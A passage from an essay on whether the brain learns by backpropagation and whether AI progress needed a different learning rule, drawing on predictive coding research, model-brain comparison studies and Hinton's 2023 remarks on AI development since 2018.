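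One reply is that gradient descent matters more than how a system computes the gradient. A network's error signals are the solution to a set of linear equations, which for the chain are δ₂ = −1 and δ₁ = 2δ₂. Backpropagation solves them by starting at the output and working back, but other methods reach the same answer. For example, every unit could start with an error signal of zero and repeatedly recalculate it from its neighbours' current error signals. The output unit's signal would be correct after one round and the hidden unit's after two. If the brain follows the gradient by any such method, the theory of gradient descent applies to it, and the absence of literal backpropagation isn't evidence that the brain learns by some unknown extra mechanism.

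A second objection is that even if the brain could run backpropagation, it may not. Predictive coding is equivalent to backpropagation only under special conditions, and it isn't settled that cortex uses predictive coding to learn. Both points weaken the case of readers who took the equivalence as evidence that the brain runs backpropagation. The mouse experiment found signals suited to each neuron's role, which is consistent with backpropagation and with several alternatives.

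Comparing networks with brain scans hasn't identified the brain's learning rule either. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares human brain activity with convolutional networks trained by backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and a rule based on spike timing. In V1, the first visual area of cortex, an untrained network resembled the brain more closely than the one trained by backpropagation. The trained networks resembled the brain more closely than the untrained one only in an area involved in recognising objects, and there they didn't differ from one another. The V1 difference disappeared when the test images were as small as the training images, and *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) finds that much of the apparent damage from backpropagation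 training came from the mismatch between training and test image sizes.

Knowing the brain's learning rule also wouldn't settle whether AI lacks something else that brains have. People might learn from fewer examples because their brains are larger, because they are born with useful instincts and specialised circuits, or because childhood prepares them for later tasks. A brain could run backpropagation and still get most of its abilities from these advantages. It could also use gradient descent as one part of a more powerful method.

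In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton questioned the argument's other premise by suggesting that backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. He had helped popularise backpropagation in the 1980s and spent much of the time since looking for a way the brain might do it. The large language models of the time had perhaps a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet they stored far more facts than any one person knows. If he is right, the fact that the brain doesn't use backpropagation is no reason to expect that deep learning is missing an idea.

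Hinton's comparison favours backpropagation on the amount of knowledge stored per connection, but people probably still need fewer examples to learn something. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a person with 100 trillion connections has roughly 40,000 for every second of life. A model with a trillion weights that trains on ten trillion tokens has ten tokens for every weight. The brain has far more connections relative to its experience than the model does, so the best learning rule for one may not be the best for the other. The models also trained on far more text than anyone could read, which accounts for some of what they know.

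### What progress since 2018 shows

Under the secret sauce argument, AI's prospects depended on a fact about the brain that neuroscientists still haven't established. AI has advanced enormously anyway. People discussing the argument in 2018 asked whether the strategy game StarCraft would require a major insight. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league by combining known methods in a network trained with backpropagation. Systems based on the transformer, a design from 2017, are also trained with backpropagation. They now write much of the world's new software, work for hours without help and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

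Researchers have had many new ideas since then, including ways to train language models with rewards and to let them reason at length before answering, but none of these replaced backpropagation. AI gained its current abilities without a different learning rule, so the claim that progress had to wait for one was wrong, whatever the brain turns out to do. A weaker version of the claim still holds, because a rule that learned as much as a child does from as little experience would be a major advance. Larger models trained on more text don't show that backpropagation can do this.

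We can learn much less from the same progress about why deep networks generalise. Nearly all the successful systems combine backpropagation with a suitable architecture, a lot of data and large scale, so we can't tell from their success how much each contributed. An informative test would keep the architecture, data and training loss the same and change only the learning rule. That is hard to arrange at the scale of modern language models, because the rivals to backpropagation have to reach the same training loss first. Dust, for instance, has so far trained only on short runs of text.
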